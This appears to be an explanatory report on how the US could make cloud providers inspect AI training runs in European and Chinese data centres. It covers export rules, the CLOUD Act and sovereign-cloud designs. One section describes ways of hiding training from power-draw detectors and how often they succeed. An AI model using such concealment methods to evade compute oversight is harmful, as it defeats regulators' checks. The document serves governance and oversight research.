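# US inspection of AI training runs and sovereign-cloud commitments in Europe and China

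## What it means to inspect a training run, and why its location matters

Inspecting an AI training run means finding out who is training a model and how much computing the training takes, then reporting this to a government. The most thorough inspections also cover the code and data used. Most leading AI developers rent their chips, so proposals usually assign inspections to the cloud companies that supply them. The largest of those companies are American and run data centres across the world. In Europe they sell "sovereign" cloud services, built or operated to limit foreign control and foreign access to data. Both European and Chinese law also restrict what a provider may hand to a foreign authority. If the US ordered a provider to inspect a customer's training run abroad, the provider could be unable to comply without breaking its commitments or the law there.

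### Training runs and rented chips

A training run is the computation that produces an AI model. The model is a long list of numbers called weights. Software feeds the model a batch of data, measures the error in its output, adjusts the weights to reduce that error, and repeats the process with the next batch. A large run repeats this cycle for weeks or months on thousands of chips. Each chip does a share of every cycle and has to exchange results with the others before the next cycle starts, so developers want the chips close together and connected by very fast links. Using the finished model, for instance to answer users' questions, is a separate kind of computation called inference.

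Few of the best-known developers own the machines they use. According to *AI Chip Owners*, a database from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, in early 2026 OpenAI got most of its computing from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic got most of its computing from Amazon and Google. Customers rent time on the hardware. The provider maintains the machines, the network between them, the power and the physical security. The customer brings its own code and data, and whatever it runs is called its workload. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (2026), a study of AI investment and output, describes the common pricing as a fee per chip-hour, with separate charges for storage and network traffic. A cloud bill is therefore already a rough measure of how much computing a customer has done.

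### Why governments look to the provider

A government worried about a dangerous model mostly has to take the developer's word for what is being trained. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) proposed cloud providers as a second source of information, and much of the later thinking goes back to that paper. It starts from the expectation that new capabilities and their risks will tend to appear first in models that take a lot of computing to train. Few companies can host such training, each typically serves several developers, and they already keep records for billing and maintenance. The precedent is banking law, which requires banks to identify their customers, keep records and report suspicious transfers. Under the proposal, cloud providers would secure the machines, keep records, check what customers declare and cut customers off where the rules required it.

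They had in mind US Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required reports on training runs above 10²⁶ operations (an operation is a single addition or multiplication). President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but 10²⁶ is still a convenient threshold for a large run.

One weakness of the scheme, which Heim and colleagues acknowledge, is that some providers are AI developers themselves or have close financial ties to one, and so have a reason to help with false reports. They call for extra outside scrutiny in those cases. Another weakness is incomplete coverage. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), a review of the methods proposed since, accepts that providers' existing data cover the core facts a regulator would want, but each provider has data only on its own machines. The scheme therefore misses developers that use their own private data centres, and a customer can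 spread its work over several providers or countries.

Most research since 2024 has examined whether anyone can reliably tell training from other computing work. The 2024 paper noted that a provider with data centres in many countries can face contradictory demands from the host country and its home country. It called for analysis of the international law but did not attempt it.

### Four depths of inspection

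An inspection mandate legally requires a provider to find out about its customers' training runs and to report on them or open them to officials. It could require any of four levels of inspection. The last column is based on a survey of providers' data by Heim and colleagues, who interviewed six commercial providers.

| Depth | What the inspector learns | Example of a record | Does the provider already have it? |
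|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Who the customer is | An account file with the company's registered name, bank details and log-in addresses | Yes |
| 2 | How large and long the run is | A rental record: type of chip, number of chips, hours of use | Yes, for billing |
| 3 | What the machines are doing, from live measurements | A trace of power draw, or of traffic between machines | Often, for maintenance |
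| 4 | What is inside the run: code, data, model weights | The training program, or a saved copy of the weights | Not normally in a form it may read |

Customers can fake much of the information in an account file, and Heim and colleagues suggest borrowing the stricter checks that banks apply to risky clients, including checks on who ultimately owns the company. A US export rule (Federal Register, 2026) made similar customer checks a licence condition for shipping certain chips to China. Rental records are much harder to falsify because the provider creates them itself and uses them to bill customers.

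A rental record doesn't show what the chips did. Twenty thousand of them might train one large model or a dozen small ones, or spend the month answering chatbot queries. Telemetry, the measurements that machines produce while working, can narrow this down because chips in a training run alternate in step between computing and exchanging results, which makes the whole building's power draw rise and fall.

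In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) describe software that follows this beat as it drifts and needs only two meter readings a second. On simulated data, it detected at least 96% of training runs at a false-alarm rate of 1% when the operator made no attempt to hide them. They then tried eight ways of hiding training, and only extreme variation in the amount of work per cycle defeated the software. In its strongest form, this method concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the software still detected at least 87% of such runs. In small-scale training, the method also required 93 to 267% more computing to reach the same result.

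In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) used a probe to record the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 chip. From five-second recordings, they distinguished training from inference and from non-AI work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not in their classifier's training data. They prefer a physical probe because an operator can fake the readings a chip reports about itself. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) relies on readings that software can collect. This approach is cheaper and suits a provider checking on its customers, but an external meter is safer if the provider is the suspect.

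These are good results, but they come from a simulation and a single chip, not a commercial data centre with many tenants. Heim and colleagues cite an earlier classifier that was right 95% of the time, but doubt that this is accurate enough, given the consequences when a provider wrongly reports a customer to a regulator.

Depth 4 differs in kind because providers design their services so that they ordinarily cannot inspect a customer's code and data. They also promise not to look without permission unless doing so is necessary to keep the machines working properly or the law requires it. A mandate at this depth would rely on the legal exception. Confidential computing, which uses hardware to isolate data from the machine's operator, might one day let a customer prove a single fact about a run without revealing the rest, but in 2024 Heim and colleagues found it still unproven in commercial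 use.

### A run of 10²⁶ operations

Suppose a German company wants to train a model using 10²⁶ operations. It rents 20,000 chips, each capable of 10¹⁵ operations a second. The chips average 40% of that speed because they spend some of their time waiting for data and for other chips.

20,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 = 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second

10²⁶ ÷ (8 × 10¹⁸) = 1.25 × 10⁷ seconds, or about 145 days

The provider can estimate this without looking at the workload. It knows the chip model, the number of chips and the hours, because it charges for them. Multiplying the chip's full speed by the number of chips and the hours gives 2.5 × 10²⁶ operations, the most the customer could have done. The provider has to guess only what percentage of full speed the chips averaged. At 30% the run comes to 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50% to 1.25 × 10²⁶, so the provider can tell from its rental records that the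 run was close to the threshold, but not whether it exceeded it. To find out, it would need utilisation readings from the chips, which belong to depth 3.

The assumed chip speed also matters. Heim and colleagues estimate that 10²⁶ operations would take around 60,000 Nvidia H100 chips 90 days at 34% utilisation. That is nearly twice as many chip-days as in the German case, and it implies a chip speed of roughly 6 × 10¹⁴ operations a second.

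They also advise providers to record the rate of computing alongside the total. If the German company trained for 72 days with one provider and then moved the half-finished model to another, neither provider's records would reach 10²⁶ operations at 40% utilisation. But both would show a customer running at 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, a rate that reaches the threshold in under five months.

### Territory and control

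Now suppose the 20,000 chips are in a German data centre run by a US hyperscaler, one of the few very large cloud companies (chiefly Amazon, Microsoft and Google). Germany and the EU have jurisdiction over the building, the machines and the staff because they are on their territory. The United States has jurisdiction over the operator because its parent company is American. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) calls the bases for these claims the territorial principle and the nationality principle. International law recognises both, and neither cancels the other. China also relies on nationality and, like the United States, has laws that compel its companies to produce data wherever they store it. Richardson and colleagues caution that whether a claim brings actual control depends on a government's power to enforce it, the company's cooperation and agreements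 between states.

Which government can inspect more easily depends on how deep the inspection goes. Account files and rental records are ordinary business records, and an American parent company can usually retrieve them from headquarters unless it has set up the foreign service to prevent that. But German officials could order a power meter fitted to the cable into the building even if the American parent objected, while US officials would need either German consent or a provider willing to send them readings from its own equipment.

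This overlap of claims is normal in Europe. The European Commission's *Cloud and AI Development Act* (2026), a legislative proposal of 3 June, reports that three non-EU hyperscalers control over 70% of the European cloud market, and that EU providers' share fell from 29% in 2017 to 15% in 2022 and has hardly moved since. The Commission's accompanying *Impact Assessment Report* (2026) puts the largest European providers, SAP and Deutsche Telekom, at 2% each. These figures are only a loose guide to who hosts AI training, because they cover the whole cloud market and *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* estimates that conventional services still bring in most of the hyperscalers' cloud revenue.

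Counts of AI chips show a similar pattern. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Not all of that is for rent, because Meta has no cloud division. The estimate is by owner and has no breakdown by country.

ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports a census by Oxford researchers of nine cloud providers' "regions", which are clusters of linked data centres. Of the 132 regions equipped with AI chips, 27 were in the EU, 26 in the United States and 22 in China. Counted by location, the EU looks equal to the United States, but regions vary in size. The researchers give their highest grade of sovereignty only to countries where domestic firms also operate the data centres, which are the United States, China and a handful of European states.

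Ownership of the building can also be misleading. The landlord hardly matters for an inspection, because the company running the machines has the rental records and the telemetry. Many European data centres belong to landlords who lease out space and power, and the European Commission notes that new capacity of this sort often goes to Amazon, Microsoft and Google, in which case the company running the machines is American. *EU’s data centre expansion will fast-track profits and power*, a critical study by the Dutch campaign group SOMO, gives the example of DATA4, which has its headquarters in France. A Canadian-linked infrastructure fund holds all the voting rights, and one of DATA4's investors says long-term contracts with "Tech giants" tie up most of the capacity.

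Richardson and colleagues estimated how much of the world's computing capacity is within US legal reach, either because it is on US soil or because a US company operates it. They collected public reports, up to the third quarter of 2024, on 775 data centre projects built or planned outside the United States. US companies operated 18% of the projects, but these made up 48% of the total investment value, and 56% of the value among projects whose reports mentioned AI. Projects operated by Chinese companies made up 5% of the total value. Using investment as a stand-in for computing capacity, and a market researcher's estimate that 54% of world capacity is on US soil, they put the share within US legal reach at 0.54 + (0.46 × 0.48), or about 76%.

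This is a rough first estimate, and it depends heavily on its inputs. Over a third of the investment value had no identified operator. Among projects with a known operator, the US share was about 75%, which would raise the total to nearly 90%. But Chinese projects are under-reported, and the European Commission puts the US share of installed data centre capacity at 42%, which would lower the total to about 70%. Even at the low end, most of the world's computing capacity would be open to a US claim by territory or by control.

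## What US law could require of a cloud provider, and how far it reaches

As of early December 2026, no federal law requires cloud providers to inspect their customers' training runs and report on them. The Commerce Department proposed such a duty in January 2024 but never finalized the rule. Providers must obey export controls, which restrict who may use advanced American chips, and hand over stored records when US investigators obtain the right order. Both duties extend to data centres abroad. The table lists the main instruments and the depth of inspection each involves.

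| Instrument | Status | Depth | Whom it would bind or binds abroad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer-identification rule (January 2024) | Proposed, never final | 1, and 2 for large training runs | Foreign resellers, through their US supplier |
| House bill on customer checks (January 2026) | Draft bill | 1 | Unclear for subsidiaries and resellers |
| Remote Access Security Act | Passed the House in January 2026, then went to the Senate | None by itself; it would widen Commerce's power to make rules | Foreign users who reach controlled chips over the internet |
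| Cloud Security Act (June 2026) | Bill | Voluntary reports only | Nobody |
| Remote-access rule (November 2026) | In force | 1, and the amount of computing | Anyone who exports, owns or operates the chips, subsidiaries included |
| CLOUD Act (2018) | In force | Any stored record, case by case | Companies under US jurisdiction, for data they control |

### The 2024 proposal and the bills that followed

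The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which also runs export controls, combined two presidential orders in its 2024 proposal. In January 2021, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, which directed Commerce to make US providers verify the identity of their foreign customers, because foreign hackers were renting American servers under false names. President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023 added a requirement to report foreign customers who train large AI models. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* (2024), a law firm's guide for clients, gives the details.

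At depth 1, a provider would have had to collect a foreign customer's name, address, ultimate owners and means of payment before opening an account. It would also have had to log the IP address and time of each access, and keep all these records for two years after the account closed. Every year it would have had to certify its checks to Commerce, which could order an audit.

The training reports would have gone to depth 2. A provider that knew of a transaction which "results or could result" in the training of a large model that might be useful for cyberattacks would have had 15 days to report it. The report would have included the customer's name and security practices, the place the request came from, the estimated number of operations and the type of chip. Commerce left the technical definition of a large model to a later notice. The drafters had in mind customers like the German company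 in the earlier example.

The reporting duty depended on what the provider knew, and the draft did not require it to install meters or analyse workloads. But knowledge included being aware that something was highly probable, so a provider could not avoid the duty by ignoring its own billing records.

The draft defined a US provider as any company organised under US law or any person in the United States. A German subsidiary organised under German law would not have met that definition, but it would have counted as a "foreign reseller" if it held an account with its parent and resold the service. The draft required resellers to run the same identity checks as US providers and to report training runs to their US supplier within 15 days. The supplier had to pass the report to Commerce within 30 days of the transaction. If a reseller failed to keep up its checks and did not fix the problem, the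 supplier had to close its account within 30 days. Commerce would thus have reached foreign companies through their contracts with American ones. A subsidiary that owned and ran its own machines would have been harder to fit into the scheme.

Commerce took comments on the proposed rule until the end of April 2024 but had issued no final rule by January 2025, when the revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to require training reports. The older order on customer identity remained, so Commerce could revive that half of the rule without a new order from the president.

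Representative Josh Gottheimer's bill *To require know your customer rules for United States cloud computing companies* (2026) would give Commerce 180 days to write rules requiring US providers to verify their foreign customers. Providers would also have to notify the intelligence agencies and the federal cybersecurity agency when anyone associated with a "specified foreign entity" was using their service. The bill takes that term from the tax code, where it mainly covers entities tied to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea.

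The bill's title refers to foreign entities that train AI models in US data centres, but its operative clauses do not limit the duty to machines on US soil. They require only identities, and nothing on the size or purpose of a run. The bill defines a US provider circularly, as a United States provider of United States services, and has no clause on subsidiaries or resellers. Commerce would have to settle those questions in its regulations.

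The Cloud Security Act, a June 2026 bill, would allow providers to make reports but not require them to. This permission would be useful because the Stored Communications Act of 1986 restricts companies that offer storage or processing to the public from giving customer records to a government body. They can do so only if they receive legal process or an exception applies, such as the customer's consent or a danger to life. A provider that notices a suspicious training run therefore generally can't report it to the US government on its own initiative.

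### The remote-access rule of November 2026

The rule that binds providers today grew out of controls on shipping chips. Hogan Lovells' *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports* traces it to November 2023, when BIS began to require a licence for advanced chips going to any company with a Chinese headquarters or parent, wherever it operated. BIS confirmed this reading in guidance issued in June 2026. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau Headquartered* (2026), the guidance let genuine data-centre operators keep using and servicing chips they already had, until further notice.

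A Chinese company that could not buy the chips could still rent them. BIS advised in 2009 and again in 2014 that its export regulations do not cover supplying computing capacity through the cloud, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Many people read that as a gap in the bureau's legal powers, and Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026) says the gap helped the Remote Access Security Act pass the House. The bill would let BIS regulate remote access. Senators of both parties support the Senate version, according to Crowell & Moring's *House Passes Remote Access Security Act to Limit Adversaries Remote Access* (2026).

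BIS went ahead under its existing powers. It announced the rule, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), on 15 November 2026, and the rule took effect on 19 November. It is an interim final rule, so it is binding immediately, but the public can still comment on it.

The rule leaves the old cloud opinions largely in place and applies the restriction to chip exports. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that will supply a significant amount of computing to a company based in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, including China. The same applies if the company's ultimate parent is based in one of those places.

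The rule covers chips already in place because the export regulations define a "transfer (in-country)" to include a change in an item's end use or end user within the same foreign country. When a data centre in Malaysia starts supplying a large Chinese customer, BIS can therefore treat the new use as a transfer of the chips, even though nobody has moved them. The owner or operator then needs a licence, even if it had no part in the original export, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains. Operators that were already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027, 90 days from the effective date, to get a licence or "face future export restrictions".

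The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. If the German company's chips reach their 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, then:

1,000 × 16 = 16,000 units a chip

12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 chips

The German company's 20,000 chips come to 320 million units, almost 27 times the threshold. A customer at the threshold would have about 750 of these chips, which at 40% of full speed would need more than ten years to perform 10²⁶ operations. So the rule applies to customers far smaller than anyone training a leading model. Because the threshold is based on the capacity supplied, a provider can apply the rule from rental records without knowing how heavily the chips were used.

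An operator in a third country must check where its customers and their ultimate parents are headquartered. BIS also requires "robust due diligence" on any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed countries. The operator must then add up the computing that such customers receive. Morrison Foerster notes that the total covers "linked data centers", meaning sites that share work and copy data as a single system, which could include much of a hyperscaler's network. The firm suggests that operators consider separating the capacity that serves Chinese customers from the rest. Indirect access counts too, so selling to a Chinese user through a reseller does not remove the need for a licence.

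The checks must continue after a customer signs up, because the customer may later grow past the threshold or be bought by a Chinese company. The general record-keeping rule in the export regulations requires parties to keep documents on covered transactions for five years, and BIS can ask to see them.

BIS's summary of the rule mentions a duty to report some chip shipments, but none to report a customer's training run. The rule adds a licence requirement for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in the United States are exempt if the transaction is reported. According to Morrison Foerster, the exporter or whoever else transfers the chips must report it.

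One exception does give providers a reason to learn what a customer is running. The licence requirement does not apply to commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or posts to show to users. A provider that relies on this exception for a large Chinese retailer needs some evidence that the chips are being used for recommendations and not to train a general model. BIS could accept the customer's written assurance, or it could come to expect telemetry.

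For the German company, the practical effect is small. Its provider only has to check that the company has no Chinese parent, and sends the US government no information about the training run. If the company had a Chinese parent, the same 20,000 chips would need a licence, and BIS would decide on the application case by case.

Even identity checks can cause legal trouble abroad. BIS's separate Affiliates Rule extends its blacklists to companies that listed firms own. Parker Poe's *New Affiliates Rule Expands Export Control Risks* (2026) warns that EU privacy law and China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law may forbid a company to obtain the ownership data it needs to comply. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) suspends that rule until 10 January 2027, but the remote-access rule is in force and also requires companies to trace ownership.

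### Pressure without a new statute

Events in June 2026 showed how much the US government can get from an AI company under its existing powers. On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. A June executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their top models up to 30 days before release. OpenAI then limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) treats the result as licensing in practice.

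These cases are good evidence that the US government has leverage over AI companies, but weaker evidence that it has the power to inspect training runs, because they involved finished models that the companies had built themselves. A developer can agree to show officials its own work. A cloud provider asked about a customer's run can't cooperate as freely, even if it wants to please the department that licenses its chips, because the Stored Communications Act bans it from handing over customer records.

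BIS can pursue the same end in a more orderly way by attaching conditions to a licence. Under the January 2026 rule on chip sales to China, applicants must list remote users who are in China, Russia, Iran or five other places, or whose ultimate parent is based there. An earlier scheme, set out in BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024), went further. It created an approval for trusted data centres in specified countries, and Export Compliance Daily (2024) reported that an approved centre might have to admit US officials for on-site inspections. The centre might also have to stop supplying computing above set limits to countries of concern.

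Under this model, an operator accepts inspection in exchange for chips. BIS could in principle make telemetry, or a report on every run above 10²⁶ operations, a condition of an export licence. But it can do this only where the export needs a licence. The November rule returned the destination-based licence requirement for advanced chips to the groups of countries that had it before 2025 and added five countries. Germany is not covered, so a provider needs a licence to ship these chips to Frankfurt only if the customer has Chinese ties.

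### Records in a foreign data centre

The US power to demand data stored abroad took its present form after a dispute over a Microsoft customer's emails. In December 2013, a magistrate judge in New York issued a warrant for the customer's account as part of a drug investigation. Microsoft handed over the account information it kept in the United States but refused to fetch the emails, which were on a server in Dublin, Ireland.

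The magistrate ruled against the company, reasoning that a warrant of this kind works much like a subpoena because no officer enters the building, and the company collects files under its control and delivers them to investigators in the United States. The federal appeals court in New York disagreed in July 2016. It held that Congress had given no sign that the Stored Communications Act applied abroad. It also reasoned that the relevant part of the Act protects privacy, so what mattered was where the customer's privacy would be invaded, which was Ireland.

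The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018. In March, Congress passed the CLOUD Act, which requires providers to "preserve, backup, or disclose" customer data in their "possession, custody, or control", whether the data is inside or outside the United States. The government obtained a new warrant under the Act, and in April the Court dismissed the case as moot.

Whether a US order reaches records held abroad now depends on whether the provider controls them. US courts generally find control where a company has the legal right to obtain a document, and some, including those in New York, also accept the practical ability to get it. A parent company usually has both over documents held by a subsidiary it wholly owns. If staff in Seattle can pull up the rental records of a Frankfurt data centre, the parent controls them. Even if the company has built its German service so that nobody in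 Seattle can, a court might still find control because the parent can order its subsidiary to hand them over. The location of the server alone is no longer a defence, but providers can ask a court to cancel an order that conflicts with foreign law.

Scholars at the University of Cologne reached the same conclusion about European data centres in a legal opinion for the German interior ministry, which became public in December 2025. They found that US access depends on the parent company's control, and that storing data in Europe does not prevent it. The opinion adds that European companies with no American parent may also come under US jurisdiction if they do enough business in the United States. The US Department of Justice described the CLOUD Act's limits in a 2019 white paper. A court must already have jurisdiction over the company, and the Act creates no new power to make a provider decrypt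 data.

The legal standard rises with the sensitivity of the data and fits the four depths fairly well. A subpoena is enough for a customer's name, address, payment details, length of service and session times, which covers depth 1 and some of depth 2. Other customer records, such as detailed usage logs, need a court order based on specific facts showing that they are relevant to a criminal investigation. The contents of an account need a warrant based on probable cause.

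Model weights probably count as contents. The provisions on remote computing cover material a customer sends to the provider and material "created by means of computer processing" of what the customer sent. Congress wrote those words in 1986 with payroll and accounting services in mind, but they describe a trained model fairly well, because the customer uploads data and code and the provider's machines turn them into weights. No court appears to have ruled on this, and a customer could object that weights are not a communication.

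Because these are tools of criminal investigation, they require a suspected crime. Training a large model isn't a crime, but wilfully breaching the export regulations is, with a maximum sentence of 20 years. If investigators suspected that a Frankfurt data centre was renting 5,000 chips to a Chinese company without a licence, they could seek the rental records from the American parent and, with probable cause, the contents of the account. They would have no comparable reason to ask about the German company's training run.

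### Jurisdiction that follows the chip

A European customer can greatly reduce its exposure to the CLOUD Act by renting from a European-owned provider. US export rules still apply, because a chip stays under US jurisdiction whoever buys it.

A chip of US origin remains subject to the rules anywhere in the world. A foreign-made chip can also be subject to them, under what export lawyers call the foreign direct product rule, if the factory relied on certain US technology, software or equipment. The leading chip factories do, so in practice the rule covers nearly all the advanced AI chips that a European provider would buy. The November rule keeps its worldwide scope for advanced computing. BIS usually disregards small amounts of US content in foreign-made goods, but Morrison Foerster points out that this allowance does not apply here, so mounting a covered chip in a European server doesn't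 take it outside the rule.

Suppose a wholly German provider, with no American shareholders or US office, runs Nvidia chips in Frankfurt. A US court would struggle to order it to produce customer records. But it would need a US licence, on the same terms as Amazon or Microsoft, to supply a Chinese company with computing power above the threshold.

BIS can enforce this without winning a case in a German court. It can add the provider to its blacklist (the Entity List) or refuse future licences, and American suppliers will then stop selling to it. That is a severe penalty for a company that needs new chips every few years.

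The rule also puts pressure on governments. BIS says it will watch for countries that tolerate evasion, and the consequences could include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export-control system. CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026) reports that Malaysia, which has drawn nearly $100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, announced within days that its data centres must comply. A host government that wants chips has good reason to help the United States check where they go. Malaysia's reaction is a poor guide to Europe's, though, because the EU has more bargaining power and its members are outside the group of countries that BIS has singled out as diversion risks.

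Jurisdiction over a chip lets BIS forbid a use or set conditions for it, and demand the records that its regulations require companies to keep, but does not give it a right to see everything the chip computes. BIS relies on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which authorises it to regulate exports, reexports and in-country transfers of items. Whether renting out time on a chip counts as a transfer is open to argument, since BIS itself long held that cloud computing was not an export, and the House passed a bill to give it power over such rentals. Morrison Foerster also calls some of BIS's claims about the legality of earlier data-centre deals contestable. A challenge would be hard to bring, because the 2018 Act exempts most BIS decisions from ordinary judicial review.

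### Stored records and new observations

A CLOUD Act order requires a provider to produce information it already has, while an inspection mandate would require it to find things out, if necessary by taking new measurements. The two may look alike to a customer in Europe, since in both cases an American company hands information to the US government.

In the German company's case, the provider holds an account file, invoices, access logs and any maintenance readings it hasn't deleted. A US order could reach all of these if the parent controls them. It could not reach a month of power readings that no one recorded, or a finding that the workload was training and not inference, because neither exists. Investigators can tell a provider to preserve existing records for 90 days, and renew the request once, but this does not require it to start recording new ones.

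US law's tools for live surveillance are poorly suited to inspecting AI training runs. A wiretap order lets the government capture the content of communications in transit. A pen-register order, which requires less evidence, covers addressing and routing information and might reach some of the traffic between machines, though hardly a building's power draw. Both orders serve a particular investigation, and the pen-register statute limits installation to the United States. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is the main exception to the territorial limit on targets. It lets the government direct US providers to help collect the communications of foreigners abroad, for intelligence purposes and without an individual warrant. But it applies to communications, each target must be someone likely to yield foreign intelligence, and Congress has only ever granted the power for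 a few years at a time.

Courts can sometimes order a company to do new technical work. In 2016 a federal magistrate ordered Apple to write software that would help the FBI unlock a dead attacker's iPhone. Apple contested the order, and the FBI dropped the case after finding another way to unlock it, so no appeals court settled how much a company must build for investigators. Even a ruling for the FBI would have concerned one phone in one investigation, so it would have given little support for permanently monitoring data centres.

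Regulatory law is a better foundation. Executive Order 13984 relies on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president regulate transactions with foreigners after declaring a national emergency. The Act also lets the president require people to keep "a full record" of such transactions and report on them before, during or after they happen. That language would support customer checks and reports on the size of foreign training runs. It might also cover live measurements, since telemetry provides a record made during a transaction. To restore the training reports, a president would only need to replace the order Trump revoked, and Commerce would then need to issue a rule.

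Two legal problems would remain. First, the Stored Communications Act bans providers from giving customer records to the government, with no obvious exception for reports that an agency requires by regulation. A provider or customer could argue that a rule under emergency powers cannot override a statute that Congress wrote specifically for these records. Second, the rule might not reach providers' foreign subsidiaries. Orders under the emergency law usually bind US persons, and Congress passed a statute in 2012 to extend Iran sanctions to the foreign subsidiaries of American companies.

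The Defense Production Act, a law on industrial readiness, also lets the government demand reports and inspect premises. Biden used it in a 2023 order to get information from American developers, and in September 2024 BIS proposed requiring quarterly reports from developers and owners of large computing clusters. That approach works better for a company reporting on its own activity in the United States than for a provider reporting on a German customer in Frankfurt.

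Export controls could reach data centres in Frankfurt if BIS required a licence there. The bureau has already claimed this authority, since its AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have imposed a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. It never enforced that rule, and the November rule formally repealed it. A future administration could write a narrower version that required a licence only for data centres hosting runs above 10²⁶ operations and made telemetry a condition of the licence. This would be the quickest way to reach depth 3 without Congress. It would also test the argument that a customer's use of a chip is a transfer, and would apply to both European and American providers.

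Congress would have to pass a statute to create a general mandate covering all customers, including Americans, whether or not any chip needed a licence. Only Congress could remove the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, and a statute would be the safest way to bind foreign subsidiaries directly. Routine access to code and weights would also require a statute, because current law requires a warrant for an account's contents. Even then, the constitutional protection against unreasonable searches would limit what Congress could order for American customers.

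Even without a reporting requirement, a record-keeping rule could give US investigators access to telemetry from large training runs. If Commerce required providers to save this telemetry for five years, an investigator with a court order could use the CLOUD Act to demand the stored records from the American parent, including those from Frankfurt, provided that the parent controlled them.

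## What sovereign-cloud services let the provider see

How much an American parent company can learn about a customer in Frankfurt depends partly on the design of the cloud service. Providers sell at least six designs as "sovereign". The weakest is an ordinary cloud with a promise about where data stays, and the strongest is a set of machines in the customer's own building with no outside connection. Most of the designs protect what a customer stores, but fewer keep rental records from the parent, and an inspection at depth 2 needs only those records.

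### Data residency: Microsoft's EU Data Boundary

A residency promise fixes where the provider stores and processes data. Microsoft finished rolling out its version, the EU Data Boundary, in February 2025. It covers the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. It applies to Azure, Microsoft's ordinary cloud platform, where customers get it for most services by choosing a European region.

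According to Microsoft's *Overview of the EU Data Boundary*, the promise covers personal data and "Customer Data", meaning everything a customer supplies through the service, including files and software. That includes the German company's code and training data, and presumably the weights it saves to Microsoft's storage. But the definition excludes technical settings and resource names. An order for 20,000 chips is a technical setting, so the boundary doesn't commit Microsoft to keeping that information in Europe unless it identifies a person. The name a customer gives its cluster is also excluded, though it may well describe the project.

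Some of the protected data also leaves Europe. Microsoft's *Continuing data transfers that apply to all EU Data Boundary Services* explains that engineers outside Europe can log in to European systems when automated tools fail to fix a fault. Microsoft grants this access for a limited time and logs it, and customers of many services can turn on Customer Lockbox to require their approval first. Security logs, with codes in place of people's names, can go to any Azure region and end up mainly in the United States. Microsoft may also copy usernames and email addresses abroad, route some traffic through other countries, and export usage counts to check its billing.

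The exceptions change over time. Microsoft originally designed Azure Resource Manager, the service that sets up rented machines, to spread all its data around the world, according to *Services temporarily excluded from the EU Data Boundary*. The company was rebuilding it in 2024, and by early 2025 customers could set it to the EU boundary themselves. Microsoft's *Change log* records that in January 2026 the company added an entry to the continuing transfers for Anthropic models that customers use through its AI services.

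If a service guarantees only data residency, the American parent company can inspect at all four depths. It has the account files, rental records and maintenance readings. It can also access code and weights, because it manages the encryption keys unless the customer arranges otherwise. At Microsoft, only the company's own rules prohibit staff from looking, and those rules make an exception for legal orders.

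In the Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), the transcript of a French parliamentary hearing on 13 May 2026, a Google executive says that, as far as he knows, Microsoft invoices French customers from Ireland and Amazon Web Services (AWS) from Luxembourg. Both billing companies belong to American groups, so their books are probably within reach of a CLOUD Act order even though they invoice from Europe.

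### Local control of staff access: Data Guardian

Microsoft announced Data Guardian in June 2025 to restrict how its engineers reach European systems. According to Microsoft's overview of its European commitments from that year, when an engineer outside Europe needs to log in to a system that holds European customers' data, Microsoft staff residing in Europe must approve the request and monitor the session in real time. Each login goes into a tamper-evident log. Each entry in such a log typically includes a digital fingerprint of the previous one, so if someone changes an old entry, the fingerprints no longer match and anyone who checks them will notice.

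The approvers in this scheme work for Microsoft. According to *Microsoft adds EU access oversight and offline AI to its sovereign cloud* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company announced on 20 October 2026 that a European partner would oversee the engineers' remote logins and a tool called Production Touch Ledger would keep the records. Outside oversight is better than a company supervising itself, but how much better depends on whether the partner can refuse a login or only watch it.

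Data Guardian applies to people logging in. Security logs and usage counts can leave through automated channels without an engineer requesting access, and Microsoft keeps account and billing records for its own business. The parent can therefore still inspect at depths 1 and 2, and probably at depth 3. Depth 4 becomes harder, because an engineer in the United States who wanted to copy the German company's weights would need approval from someone in Europe, who might refuse on the grounds that EU law forbids the transfer. Even a secret US order would leave an entry in the log if Microsoft carried it out this way.

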